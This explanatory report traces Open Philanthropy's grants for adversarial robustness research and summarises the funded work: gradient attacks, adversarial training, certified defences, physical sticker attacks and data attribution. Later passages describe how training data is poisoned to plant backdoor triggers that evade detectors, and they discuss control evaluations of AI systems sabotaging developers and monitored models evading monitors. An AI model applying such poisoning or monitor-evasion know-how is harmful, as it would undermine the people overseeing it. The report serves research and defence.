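These five grants total $1,402,235, about 26% of the amount for 2021. The budget for technical AI safety grew over the same period. Cotra estimates that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for it in 2022, and the two robustness grants known from that year were roughly 2% of that.

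Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan nearly four times as much in 2022 as in 2021. The first grant paid for a postdoctoral researcher's work, while the second supported research that Raghunathan led as a professor. Xie received a second grant about a year before the first was due to end. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023) does not indicate a change in direction.

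Among the new recipients, Bethge received almost as much as Brendel had at the same university, and Open Philanthropy again described the work as a way to improve AI safety. Open Philanthropy described Zhang's work as research on the robustness of language models, which it had not mentioned in any of the known descriptions from 2021.

Xiao's grant suggests that an award date is not a reliable guide to when the research started. According to a March 2024 update to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022), $180,707 of the original $200,000 remained when Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The update came about nineteen months into the three-year grant, and less than 10% of the money had been spent.

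Dawn Song also received a grant on a different subject. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,390,000 over three years for a test of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025). This was ten times Song's robustness grant, which funded research on attacks against AI models.

No later grant to Hein, Brendel, Kolter or Jia is on record, but the evidence is thin. Open Philanthropy's *University of Tübingen* page lists only the 2021 grants to Hein and Brendel, but it leaves out Bethge's, which Open Philanthropy filed under the spelling "Tuebingen". A new grant for Brendel might have gone to the Max Planck Institute instead. It is unclear whether Mądry, Wagner, Schmidt, Tsipras or Santurkar received further support.

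The lack of a second grant does not mean that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, since a researcher may not have asked for one or may have found money elsewhere. Kolter, for example, later joined a $10 million safety programme founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes his project as a study of why attacks developed for one AI model also work on others.

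### The 2025 call for proposals

In 2025, Open Philanthropy again made adversarial research an explicit priority, which by then focused mainly on language models. It expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, more than seven times the total of the 2021 robustness grants. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, the first of which was "adversarial machine learning".

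In the call, Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now named, explained why studying worst-case behaviour matters for safety. Four years earlier, it had offered only the phrase "as a means to improve AI safety". The funder now noted that developers had failed to build models that reliably follow their safety rules. It argued that testing should work as a contest in which one team tries to make a system obey a rule with very high reliability and another looks for rare cases where the system breaks it. It considered such contests necessary for making catastrophic failure unlikely.

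The adversarial group had five areas. Open Philanthropy marked all but the last as favourites:

- **Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment:** finding inputs that lead a model to pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid.
- **Control evaluations:** testing whether safeguards would hold if the AI systems inside them were trying to sabotage their developers.
- **Backdoors:** planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, then testing whether standard methods can find or remove it.
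- **Alternatives to adversarial training:** making a model's worst behaviour better by other means, such as latent adversarial training.
- **Robust unlearning:** removing dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that an attacker with the model's weights cannot recover it.

Most of the image research that the 2021 grantees were known for probably would not have qualified for the jailbreak area, which excluded simple mistakes. Open Philanthropy also preferred research on bad behaviour that arises by accident to research on behaviour that an attacker requests, and described this as an interest in safety more than security. It was less interested in prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in a text it is processing, because studies of that problem usually test rules given in the prompt rather than rules learned in training.

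These preferences address much of the criticism that Gilmer and colleagues had made in 2018. Researchers now had to say which harmful behaviour concerned them and show that the model could carry it out. But accidental failures are harder to study than attacks, since nobody has a precise definition of an input that "might occur naturally". Open Philanthropy invited proposals to develop one, and suggested searching records of real use or only texts to which a language model assigns high probability.

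Open Philanthropy also explained why it wanted robust models even if a second AI system could watch for bad behaviour. The monitor would have its own weaknesses, and a human attacker or the monitored model might learn to evade it. This is close to FAR.AI's point about reward models.

One grant from the call went to Carnegie Mellon. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) lists $584,108 over two years for professors Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. Nine of the twelve robustness grants made in 2021 each provided less than that over their full terms.

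### The position in 2026

Coefficient Giving now has far more money for AI, and finds it harder to hire people who can decide how to spend it. In 2025 its technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, which trains safety researchers. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), writing as lukeprog in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year.

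Coefficient Giving has also changed how it chooses grants. Muehlhauser writes that staff still fund outside proposals and renew earlier grants, but increasingly identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start a new organisation. His examples of what is missing include independent auditors, a scorecard for AI companies and better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. To make time for this work, Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals.

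A small grant that lets a professor hire two students fits this approach less well than it did in 2021, because it takes staff time to investigate and moves little money. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. There is no public figure for how much current spending goes to adversarial robustness. The technical team plans further calls for proposals, and one of its programme officers, Max Nadeau, used to research robustness.

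## What had the chosen researchers done before 2021?

Most of Open Philanthropy's choices are easy to understand from the researchers' earlier work. Mądry's group had developed the defence that held up best against small changes to images. Wagner and Hein had shown that many other defences were much weaker than their inventors believed. Kolter had worked out the exact guarantee behind the only certified defence that could run on large photographs at the time. Most of the others were known for a particular attack, defence or test.

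### Wagner and defensive distillation

In 2016 defensive distillation looked like one of the most promising defences. In its first tests it had cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also withstood the one-step gradient attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, both then at Berkeley, found that the attacks had failed because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explained the problem and built attacks that avoided it.

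A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z stands for the logits and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at 100. When the second network goes into use, the developer sets the temperature back to 1. But this network has learned to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by 100, so without the division its probabilities become extreme.

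Suppose the logits of two classes would ordinarily differ by 5. The less likely class has a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. After distillation the gap is 500 and the probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which has 217 zeros after the decimal point. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a small number to zero. It usually rounds the gradient to zero too, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

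Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits and skips the probabilities. To make the network answer with a chosen wrong class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max(highest logit of any other class − logit of t, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second stays above zero until t has the highest logit, and the attack searches for the smallest constant c that achieves this. On distilled networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image, though it needed slightly larger changes than it did without distillation. For the digits, the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, rose from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner considered this increase almost worthless as protection.

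A month earlier, the same two researchers had been nearly as successful with a simpler method, described in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They took an existing attack, scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The original tests had therefore measured a weakness in the attacks they used.

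### Mądry and adversarial training

Adversarial training was several years old when Mądry's group took it up, but earlier versions mostly used the one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from the worst-case objective given earlier:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, and the maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's part of the problem. If the worst-case error is close to zero, no attack within the limit can succeed.

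Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the group approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit, so that each value is at most 8 away from the original.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the error.
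3. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than 8 from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves.

In symbols, each move is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the step of 2 and Π is the pulling back. Take a colour value of 100 that starts at 97, and suppose that the gradient always points upwards. The value goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth move would take it to 109, so the attack sets it to 108, where it stays. In a real attack the direction can reverse along the way, because the gradient changes as the other values move. This is the advantage over the one-step attack, which computes the gradient only once.

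The developer then adjusts the model to lower its error on the attacked image, and runs the attack again the next time that image comes up. Danskin's theorem implies that improving the model on the worst image also improves it on the worst-case objective. The theorem does not strictly apply, because the networks are not smooth functions and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the worst-case error fell steadily during training.

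They also had to show that the attack was strong enough to train against. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. It produced many different altered images, but the model's error was nearly the same on all of them. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a model trained against this one would therefore resist the others.

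On CIFAR-10, their best network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Training on the one-step attack alone gave no protection against multi-step attacks at this perturbation limit. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class. The group called the CIFAR-10 figures "still far from satisfactory", published its code and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

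### Which defences survived?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven hid or scrambled the gradient, as defensive distillation had. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

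Defences can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient in different ways, and each required a different attack. Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but uses a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences make random changes to each image, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence involves such a long calculation that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables.

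Adversarial training did not hide its gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims that Mądry's group had made for it. They measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The other defence whose claims stood was a variant of adversarial training for which less had been claimed. One of the broken defences, a new way of encoding pixels, made adversarial training worse when the two were combined. Its inventors had reported 80% accuracy under attack for the combination, but a stronger attack reduced this to 30% because the network had been trained only against a weak one.

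Cihang Xie's defence was among those that failed completely. It resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Xie and co-authors had thought it computationally impossible to attack all the possible versions at once, but an attack that averaged over randomly drawn versions reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Xie's next defence built on adversarial training. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) noticed that a tiny change to an image causes a lot of noise in the patterns a network computes from it. They added blocks partway through the network to smooth these patterns. Each block adds the smoothed version back to the original, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Combined with adversarial training, the blocks reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under a ten-step attack,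 compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. The combined method also won a 2018 competition against 48 attackers whose methods the defenders did not know. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the smoothing, because adversarial training alone contributes a good deal.

### Hein and automatic testing

Breaking defences one at a time took expert work, and new ones kept appearing. By 2020 the field had detailed advice on testing, but even researchers who tried to follow it sometimes got the answer badly wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the need to adjust an attack's settings for every new defence. They designed AutoAttack, a test with no settings to adjust. It consists of four attacks:

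- APGD-CE is a version of the attack from Mądry's group that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then continues from the best point it has found.
- APGD-DLR searches in the same way but uses a different measure of success, explained below.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- Square Attack tries random changes and watches the model's scores. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

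The measure in APGD-DLR stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same number, so inflating them, as defensive distillation did, no longer defeats the attack. The measure is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. With logits 100 times larger, the ratio is (500 − 300) ÷ (500 − 100), which is also 0.5.

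AutoAttack counts a model as wrong on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks proved necessary. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 89.48% of the images correctly under APGD-CE, but none under APGD-DLR. Against another defence, FAB had no effect, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%. All four together cut it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose answers did not depend on chance. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The worst result was for a model that classifies handwritten digits, which fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The remaining model differed from its reported figure by only 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with an attack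 that required far more computation.

In the comparison, the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several newer defences had been reported to beat it but were clearly weaker. One had a reported accuracy of 66.9% but scored 26.93%. The strongest models all used some form of adversarial training, often with extra training data.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes its later use to produce the scores on the RobustBench leaderboard.

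Wieland Brendel, also at Tübingen, had worked on the same problem but assumed an attacker who knows much less about the model. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves in small random steps towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong. On three ImageNet networks it found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which requires full access to the model. It also worked on two commercial systems, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities. Brendel later returned to gradient attacks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which made them less likely to fail when a model's gradients are misleading.

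### Raghunathan, Kolter and certified defences

Even when AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, one may exist. Aditi Raghunathan, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was among the first to train networks together with a proof that none exists. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented a network that classifies handwritten digits and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its error above 35%. The method worked only for networks with a single hidden layer, but the same researchers' *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) extended it to deeper networks, including ones trained without this kind of proof in mind.

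Such proofs follow the calculation inside the network, which becomes impractical for large networks. Zico Kolter had helped develop one of these methods before he turned to randomized smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. Other researchers had invented the technique and used it on ImageNet, but their proofs guaranteed less protection than it actually provided. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact guarantee.

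To classify a photograph, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and asks an ordinary network about all of them. The most common answer wins. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change smaller than

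R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99,

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The guarantee holds because a small change to the photograph barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the network can't give one answer on nearly all of the first cloud and a different answer on most of the second. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a change of size r, the share of copies with the winning answer is at least

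Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. In the example, the winning answer starts with 99% of the copies. A change of size 0.5 leaves it with at least 91%, and a change of size 1.0 with at least 63%. At 1.16 the minimum reaches 50%, and another answer could win. No better formula is possible without knowing more about the network, because for any larger change there is some classifier with the same p whose answer flips.

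The radius of 1.16 limits the total change to an image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. This is a different threat model from 8/255 or 4/255, which limit the change to each value separately. An attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels and alter them drastically. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and spreading the change evenly would alter each by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 4/255 would give a total of about 6.1, far outside the guarantee.

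On a sample of 500 ImageNet test photographs, the smoothed classifier classified 49% correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 67%. Adding more noise allowed larger guaranteed radii but made the classifier less accurate. At a radius of 1.0, it classified 37% correctly with the guarantee, and its ordinary accuracy was 57%. At 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

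The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate, which needs far fewer copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the method cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

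### Failures beyond small changes

Three of the other grantees were known for work in which nobody makes tiny changes to every pixel.

Dawn Song of Berkeley had helped extend adversarial examples from digital images to physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov, Song and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they targeted misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) says the classifier took it for a speed limit sign, and cites a test in which the same attack failed against leading object detectors. Detectors have to find signs in a whole scene, as a self-driving car must, so the experiment showed less about real cars than its use of a real stop sign might suggest.

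Robin Jia worked on text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test without changing the correct answers. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Most readers can judge this threat model for themselves, because the added sentence is visible and would rarely fool a person.

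Ludwig Schmidt, who had co-written the adversarial training paper, had moved on to studying failures that involve no attacker. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019), he and three colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, although every model they tested should have done about as well as before. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Both findings are evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had merely taught researchers to fit the old test images.

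### Who had worked with whom?

Mądry and three of the early-career grantees had a common background. Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras were both at MIT when they wrote the adversarial training paper with Mądry. Shibani Santurkar was Mądry's student, and had written with Mądry and Tsipras about why robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 for Mądry's research, and its grants for Schmidt, Tsipras and Santurkar bring the total to

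$1,430,000 + $730,000 + $330,792 + $330,792 = $2,821,584

About half the money for the twelve grants (52.5%) went to people who had come out of one line of work, although not all of them intended to continue that work. Schmidt's research on new test sets was already fairly different from adversarial training, and without Schmidt's grant the share is 39%.

Two more of the grantees, Jia and Raghunathan, had both written papers with Percy Liang at Stanford. Some of the grantees' co-authors later received robustness grants themselves, including Matthias Bethge, who worked on the Boundary Attack with Brendel, and Chaowei Xiao, who worked on the road signs with Song.

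Criticism also connected some of the researchers. Wagner and co-authors broke Xie's first defence, then thanked Xie for discussing it with them, and Mądry and Raghunathan for comments on a draft. Carlini had also written papers with Tsipras, Brendel and Mądry, and with Catherine Olsson before Olsson became a grantmaker.

Robustness was a small field, so a stranger listing its most prominent researchers would probably have chosen many of the same people, with the same links between them. Almost any such list would have included the established professors. The many links could therefore reflect the size of the field rather than the funder's reliance on recommendations within a circle of acquaintances. Personal recommendation is a more plausible explanation for the early-career choices, particularly Santurkar and Tsipras, who came from the same group and received identical amounts.

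### The ICLR workshop of May 2021

Several of the researchers met Olsson at an online workshop on 7 May 2021, "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems", part of that year's ICLR conference. According to ICLR (2021), the workshop aimed to bring together security researchers, who had been studying worst-case attacks on models, and safety researchers, who had been studying rules that a system must never break, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. The topics in ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) ranged from attacks and certified defences to "futuristic concerns about AI safety".

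Open Philanthropy recommended $3,000 for the workshop and had also given support in May 2020. The money paid for a $1,000 best paper award, a $500 honourable mention and free conference registration for several researchers. The honourable mention went to the RobustBench paper, which Hein co-wrote. Four years later, Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the winning paper, received an Open Philanthropy grant for research on unlearning.

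The nine speakers ICLR listed included Wagner, Kolter, Mądry and Raghunathan, along with Olsson and Alan Yuille, who co-wrote Xie's feature denoising paper. Olsson also sat on a panel with Mądry, Raghunathan and the computer scientist Ben Zhao, according to ICLR's *Panel Discussion #2* (2021).

The programme is good evidence that Olsson and these researchers knew one another's work by May 2021, but little evidence of how Open Philanthropy selected them. If the months in its database are right, Open Philanthropy had already made six of the twelve grants by the end of February, including those for Mądry and Wagner. Kolter's grant dates from the month of the workshop and Raghunathan's from three months later, but an investigation usually begins well before an award, and someone who worked on robustness could have known of both researchers without the workshop.

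## What did the MIT group and its two former students at Stanford produce?

Mądry's group at MIT received the largest of the 2021 grants. Over the next two and a half years, the group shifted its attention from attacks on finished models to the data that models learn from. In five papers published between October 2021 and July 2023, members of the group thank Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation and DARPA (the US military's research agency). In the earliest, they also thank the US Air Force. At least three of the papers cite the same DARPA contract. The acknowledgements don't break down the funding, so Open Philanthropy's share of each paper is unknown.

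### A guarantee against stickers

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, October 2021) is the paper closest to the grant's stated purpose. Its aim was a certified defence against adversarial patches, where an attacker may change the pixels in one small area of a photograph in any way but may not touch the rest. A sticker on a road sign is roughly this kind of attack, so the threat model is more realistic than one in which every pixel can change by up to 8/255.

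They started from an existing method, derandomized smoothing, in which a classifier predicts what a photograph shows from a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with everything else masked. It repeats this with the strip starting one pixel further along each time, wrapping around at the edge, so a photograph 224 pixels wide gives 224 predictions. The method outputs the most common one.

A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 strips of width b. For a patch 32 pixels square, which covers 2% of the photograph, that is

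32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips

At most, the attacker can turn 50 votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 100. Suppose 150 strips vote "cat" and 40 vote "dog". After the worst possible attack, the count is 100 to 90, and "cat" still wins. If the count starts at 140 to 45, the attacker might turn it into 90 to 95, so the classifier can't certify that photograph. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method uses no random sampling, so its guarantee has no statistical error.

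The group replaced the convolutional networks that did the guessing in earlier versions with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels step by step and have to process the masked area too. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and compares all of them with one another, so it can leave out the squares that are fully masked. This made the transformer faster and better at recognising strips.

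| Classifier, tested on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), no defence | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
| ViT-B (transformer), no defence | 81.8% | none | 0.95 |
| PatchGuard, the best earlier defence | 55.1% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| ResNet-50 with strips | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-B with strips | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
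| ViT-B with every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-B is a larger network than ResNet-50, so part of the gain comes from size. But ViT-S, a transformer close to ResNet-50 in size, still certified 31.6%, about 13 points more than ResNet-50 did with the same strips.

With strips 37 pixels wide, ViT-B's ordinary accuracy rose to 73.2% and its certified accuracy barely changed, leaving most photographs without a guarantee. The same transformer reaches 81.8% without a defence, nearly nine points higher. Salman and colleagues instead compare the 73.2% with the 76.1% of an undefended ResNet-50, which makes the loss look smaller, and conclude that the guarantee sacrifices little accuracy.

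No attack within the threat model can break the certificate, but other researchers got better results on the same task. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a 2% patch, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The method covers parts of the photograph and checks whether the answer changes.

### Predicting a model from its training data

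The group's next large project had no attacker in it. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked how a network's answer on one particular photograph depends on which images it learned from. Retraining the network on every possible selection of training images would answer the question, but there are far too many selections. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts the result of retraining without doing it:

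margin ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

Here sⱼ is 1 if the network's training set includes image j and 0 if it doesn't, and θⱼ is the weight of that image. Each test photograph has its own set of weights. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

Suppose the formula for one photograph of a cat starts at θ₀ = −1.0 and only four training images have weights other than zero:

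| Training image | Weight |
|---|---|
| A near-duplicate of the cat | +0.9 |
| A cat in the same pose | +0.6 |
| A cat of the same colour | +0.3 |
| A dog that looks like the cat | −0.4 |

With all four in the training set, the predicted margin is −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.4 = +0.4, and the network classifies the photograph correctly. Without the near-duplicate, the margin is −0.5 and the network gets the photograph wrong. Removing only the dog raises the margin to +0.8.

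To find the weights, the researchers train many networks on random selections of the training images and record each network's margin on the photograph. They then choose the weights that minimise

the average of (predicted margin − actual margin)² + λ(|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|)

The second term penalizes nonzero weights, so most end up at exactly zero. The same networks are used for every test photograph, which saves a lot of work. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, for a total of about 59 processor-days. They released predictions from four million networks, including those trained on selections of other sizes and on a second collection of satellite pictures.

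On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it pools all the test photographs, some of which are much easier than others whatever the training set. In a harder test, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their likely effect on one photograph, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. The researchers say it is still an open question why a sum of separate contributions should describe something as complicated as training a neural network.

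The formula also shows how fragile many answers are. For about half of 300 test photographs, removing about 200 or 250 well-chosen training images (the paper gives both figures, and either is at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough to make retrained networks answer wrongly. For a fifth of the photographs, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels would flip the answer on half of the test photographs.

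These last results connect datamodels to adversarial robustness, although the paper presents them mainly as facts about learning. They apply to an attacker who tampers with the training data but not the test photograph. Wrong labels on 35 of the 50,000 images would be hard to spot, but the attacker would need a different 35 for each photograph and would have to know the training set well enough to choose them.

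Large weights also point to training images that resemble the test image. The researchers showed such pairs to paid annotators, and for about 10% of CIFAR-10's test images, a majority judged that the image came from the same scene as a training image. CIFAR-10 is also the standard test for robust accuracy, so scores on it may partly reflect memorization.

### TRAK and the cost of retraining

Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate similar weights from a handful of trained models. The procedure has five steps:

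1. Treat the trained network as a linear function of its parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. Each training example then matters only through its gradient, which lists how the network's output on that example would respond to a change in each parameter.
2. Shorten each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
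3. Apply a standard formula from logistic regression that estimates the effect of leaving out one training example.
4. Repeat with several networks trained on different random selections, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

For a single network, the formula in step 3 gives training example i the score

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the test example and the training example, Φ is the table of all the training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the training example's correct label. To see what it does, suppose that each shortened gradient is a single number. Three training examples have gradients of 2, 1 and −1, so ΦᵀΦ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The test example's gradient is 3, and the network gives the correct labels of the three training examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The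 scores are:

- 3 × 2 ÷ 6 × 0.1 = 0.10
- 3 × 1 ÷ 6 × 0.5 = 0.25
- 3 × (−1) ÷ 6 × 0.5 = −0.25

The training example with a gradient of 2 has the largest gradient in the test example's direction, but it gets a low score because the network is already confident about it, so leaving it out would change little. The example with a negative gradient makes the answer worse.

Park and colleagues compared methods by training networks on 100 random halves of the data and checking how well each method could rank the halves, from best to worst, by the result they produced on a test example. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. On average, TRAK performed about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, and it clearly beat other methods that need little computation. Its predictions for a single example were still rough, with a score on CIFAR-10 of only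 about 0.36 using a hundred networks, or 0.33 using saved copies from five training runs.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to find where a language model had learned particular facts. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on short texts and used TRAK to look for the texts that stated each fact. TRAK scored 0.42 out of 1 for how near the top of its list the right texts appeared, while an ordinary text search that ignored the model scored 0.77. The researchers then removed the texts each method had picked and trained the model again. Removing TRAK's choices cut accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the text search's choices and 12% for the texts that actually stated the facts.

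So the texts that support an answer often differ from the texts that produced it. A model might learn what to call someone from Korea partly from a sentence about someone from Bulgaria. The texts that produced a behaviour matter more to anyone who wants to know why a model behaves badly, but text search can't identify them.

### Finding planted backdoors

To plant a backdoor, or hidden trigger, an attacker might add a small red square to 1% of the training images and label them all "dog". The trained model works normally, except that it answers "dog" when shown a picture with a red square. Most defences look for training images that stand out from the rest.

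Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this can't work in general. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made models more likely to predict "cat". Every altered picture was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag real pictures of cats in hats too. Some triggers also occur without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

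Any defence therefore has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average margin on images with a given feature, when exactly k training images with that feature were available. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the gain from one more example. The attacker needs a few poisoned images to have a large effect, so a successful trigger should be strong. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

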